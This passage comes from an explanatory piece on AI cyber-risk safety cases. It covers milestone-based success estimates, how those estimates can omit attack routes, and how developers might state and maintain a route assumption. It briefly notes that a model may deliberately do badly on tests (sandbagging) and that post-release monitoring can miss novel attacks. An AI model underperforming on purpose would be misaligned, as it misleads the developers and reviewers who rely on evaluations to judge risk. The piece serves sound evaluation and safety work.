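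They are less useful for estimating the danger from a real attack. A company doesn't lock its file server with a key that exists only on one employee's computer. Adding such a lock to the database task described earlier would make the software flaw useless and lower the persistent agent's success rate from about 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The chained estimate would then be exact for the task, but the real company would still have the flaw.

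Ghanem makes a related criticism, that networks built for training people often have "artificially narrow action spaces" because they are meant to demonstrate a single weakness. An attack on a real company network involves open-ended exploration, and many of the weaknesses an attacker finds lead nowhere. A forced task leaves out most of this exploration and most of these dead ends. The agent learns from each locked file what to look for next, which can make the task easier, although the lock also removes shortcuts that would have helped.

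### Stating the assumption in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for cyberattacks starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides that claim into *risk models*, each specifying an attacker, a method and a target. For each risk model, the developer chooses test tasks and argues from the results that the model can't give the attacker significant help.

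Wherever the template replaces a claim with several narrower ones, it adds a side-claim that the narrower ones are together enough to establish the original. The developer might support the choice of risk models with outside expert reviews, for example. Other side-claims remain assumptions without evidence, including the claim that a test can understate a model's ability for only two main reasons: the evaluators didn't do enough to bring the ability out, or the model deliberately did badly.

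A chained estimate can be too low for a third reason, even if the evaluators prepared the model well and it did its best: it can omit routes by which the model could succeed. Goemans and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote on training a model with expert demonstrations. The model might fail to learn the demonstrated method but have another successful strategy "that the evaluators did not think of". A developer who uses milestones should add a separate side-claim that the estimate covers all the routes that matter, and support it with evidence.

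The template deals with some unforeseen attacks by dividing cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers test for conventional attacks and rely on monitoring after release to catch novel ones, with plans to revise the safety case and to take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm could occur faster than a developer can respond, and that nobody can effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public.

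Both monitoring and testing can miss an unlisted route. The software flaw in the database task is a conventional weakness, so people monitoring for new kinds of attack might not notice it. The tests would miss it too, because the expert left it out of the milestones. The claim about conventional attacks therefore has to cover unlisted combinations of familiar steps.

A developer could state the route assumption for the two-layer example like this:

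On the test network as scanned before the runs, the agent reaches the database in at most 2.2% of runs. Of this, 1.2% covers routes inside the network. It is an upper limit calculated from failed trials at 97.5% confidence, and it assumes that every such route crosses both boundaries. The other 1% is an allowance, set by judgement, for routes outside the network, such as copies of the database held elsewhere.

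This wording separates the measured part from the judgement, so a reviewer can dispute the 1% without repeating the trials. The evidence should include the network scan, the starting states for each layer, the rule for deciding which shortcuts count as success, the number of experts who looked for ways around the boundaries, and how much their findings overlapped.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that later safety cases might assign probabilities to claims instead of treating them as true or false. The assumption that every route has been listed is a good candidate, since no list is certain to be complete. They also warn that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks on which a model does badly. Evaluators may be tempted in the same way when choosing milestones, because adding a hard but unnecessary one lowers the estimated chance of success. An outside reviewer should therefore take each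 milestone with a low pass rate and try to reach the goal without it.

Some newer tests, such as "Zero Energy" and FrontierCyber, avoid the assumption by giving the agent a goal and no planned route. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Any route to the goal counts, so a missing milestone can't make these figures too low. But neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest group, and for those the failed full runs give only a weak upper limit on the success rate. A developer who wants to claim a much lower rate would again need milestones or cuts, and the assumptions that go with them.

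The claim also needs conditions under which it expires. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) emphasises that engineers in safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. A new tool for the agent, a larger token budget or a change to the network should each prompt a review of the route assumption. So should any success by an unlisted route, even if a different model achieved it on an easier version of the task. After such a success, the developer should test the released model on that route and recalculate the limit before relying on the safety case again.
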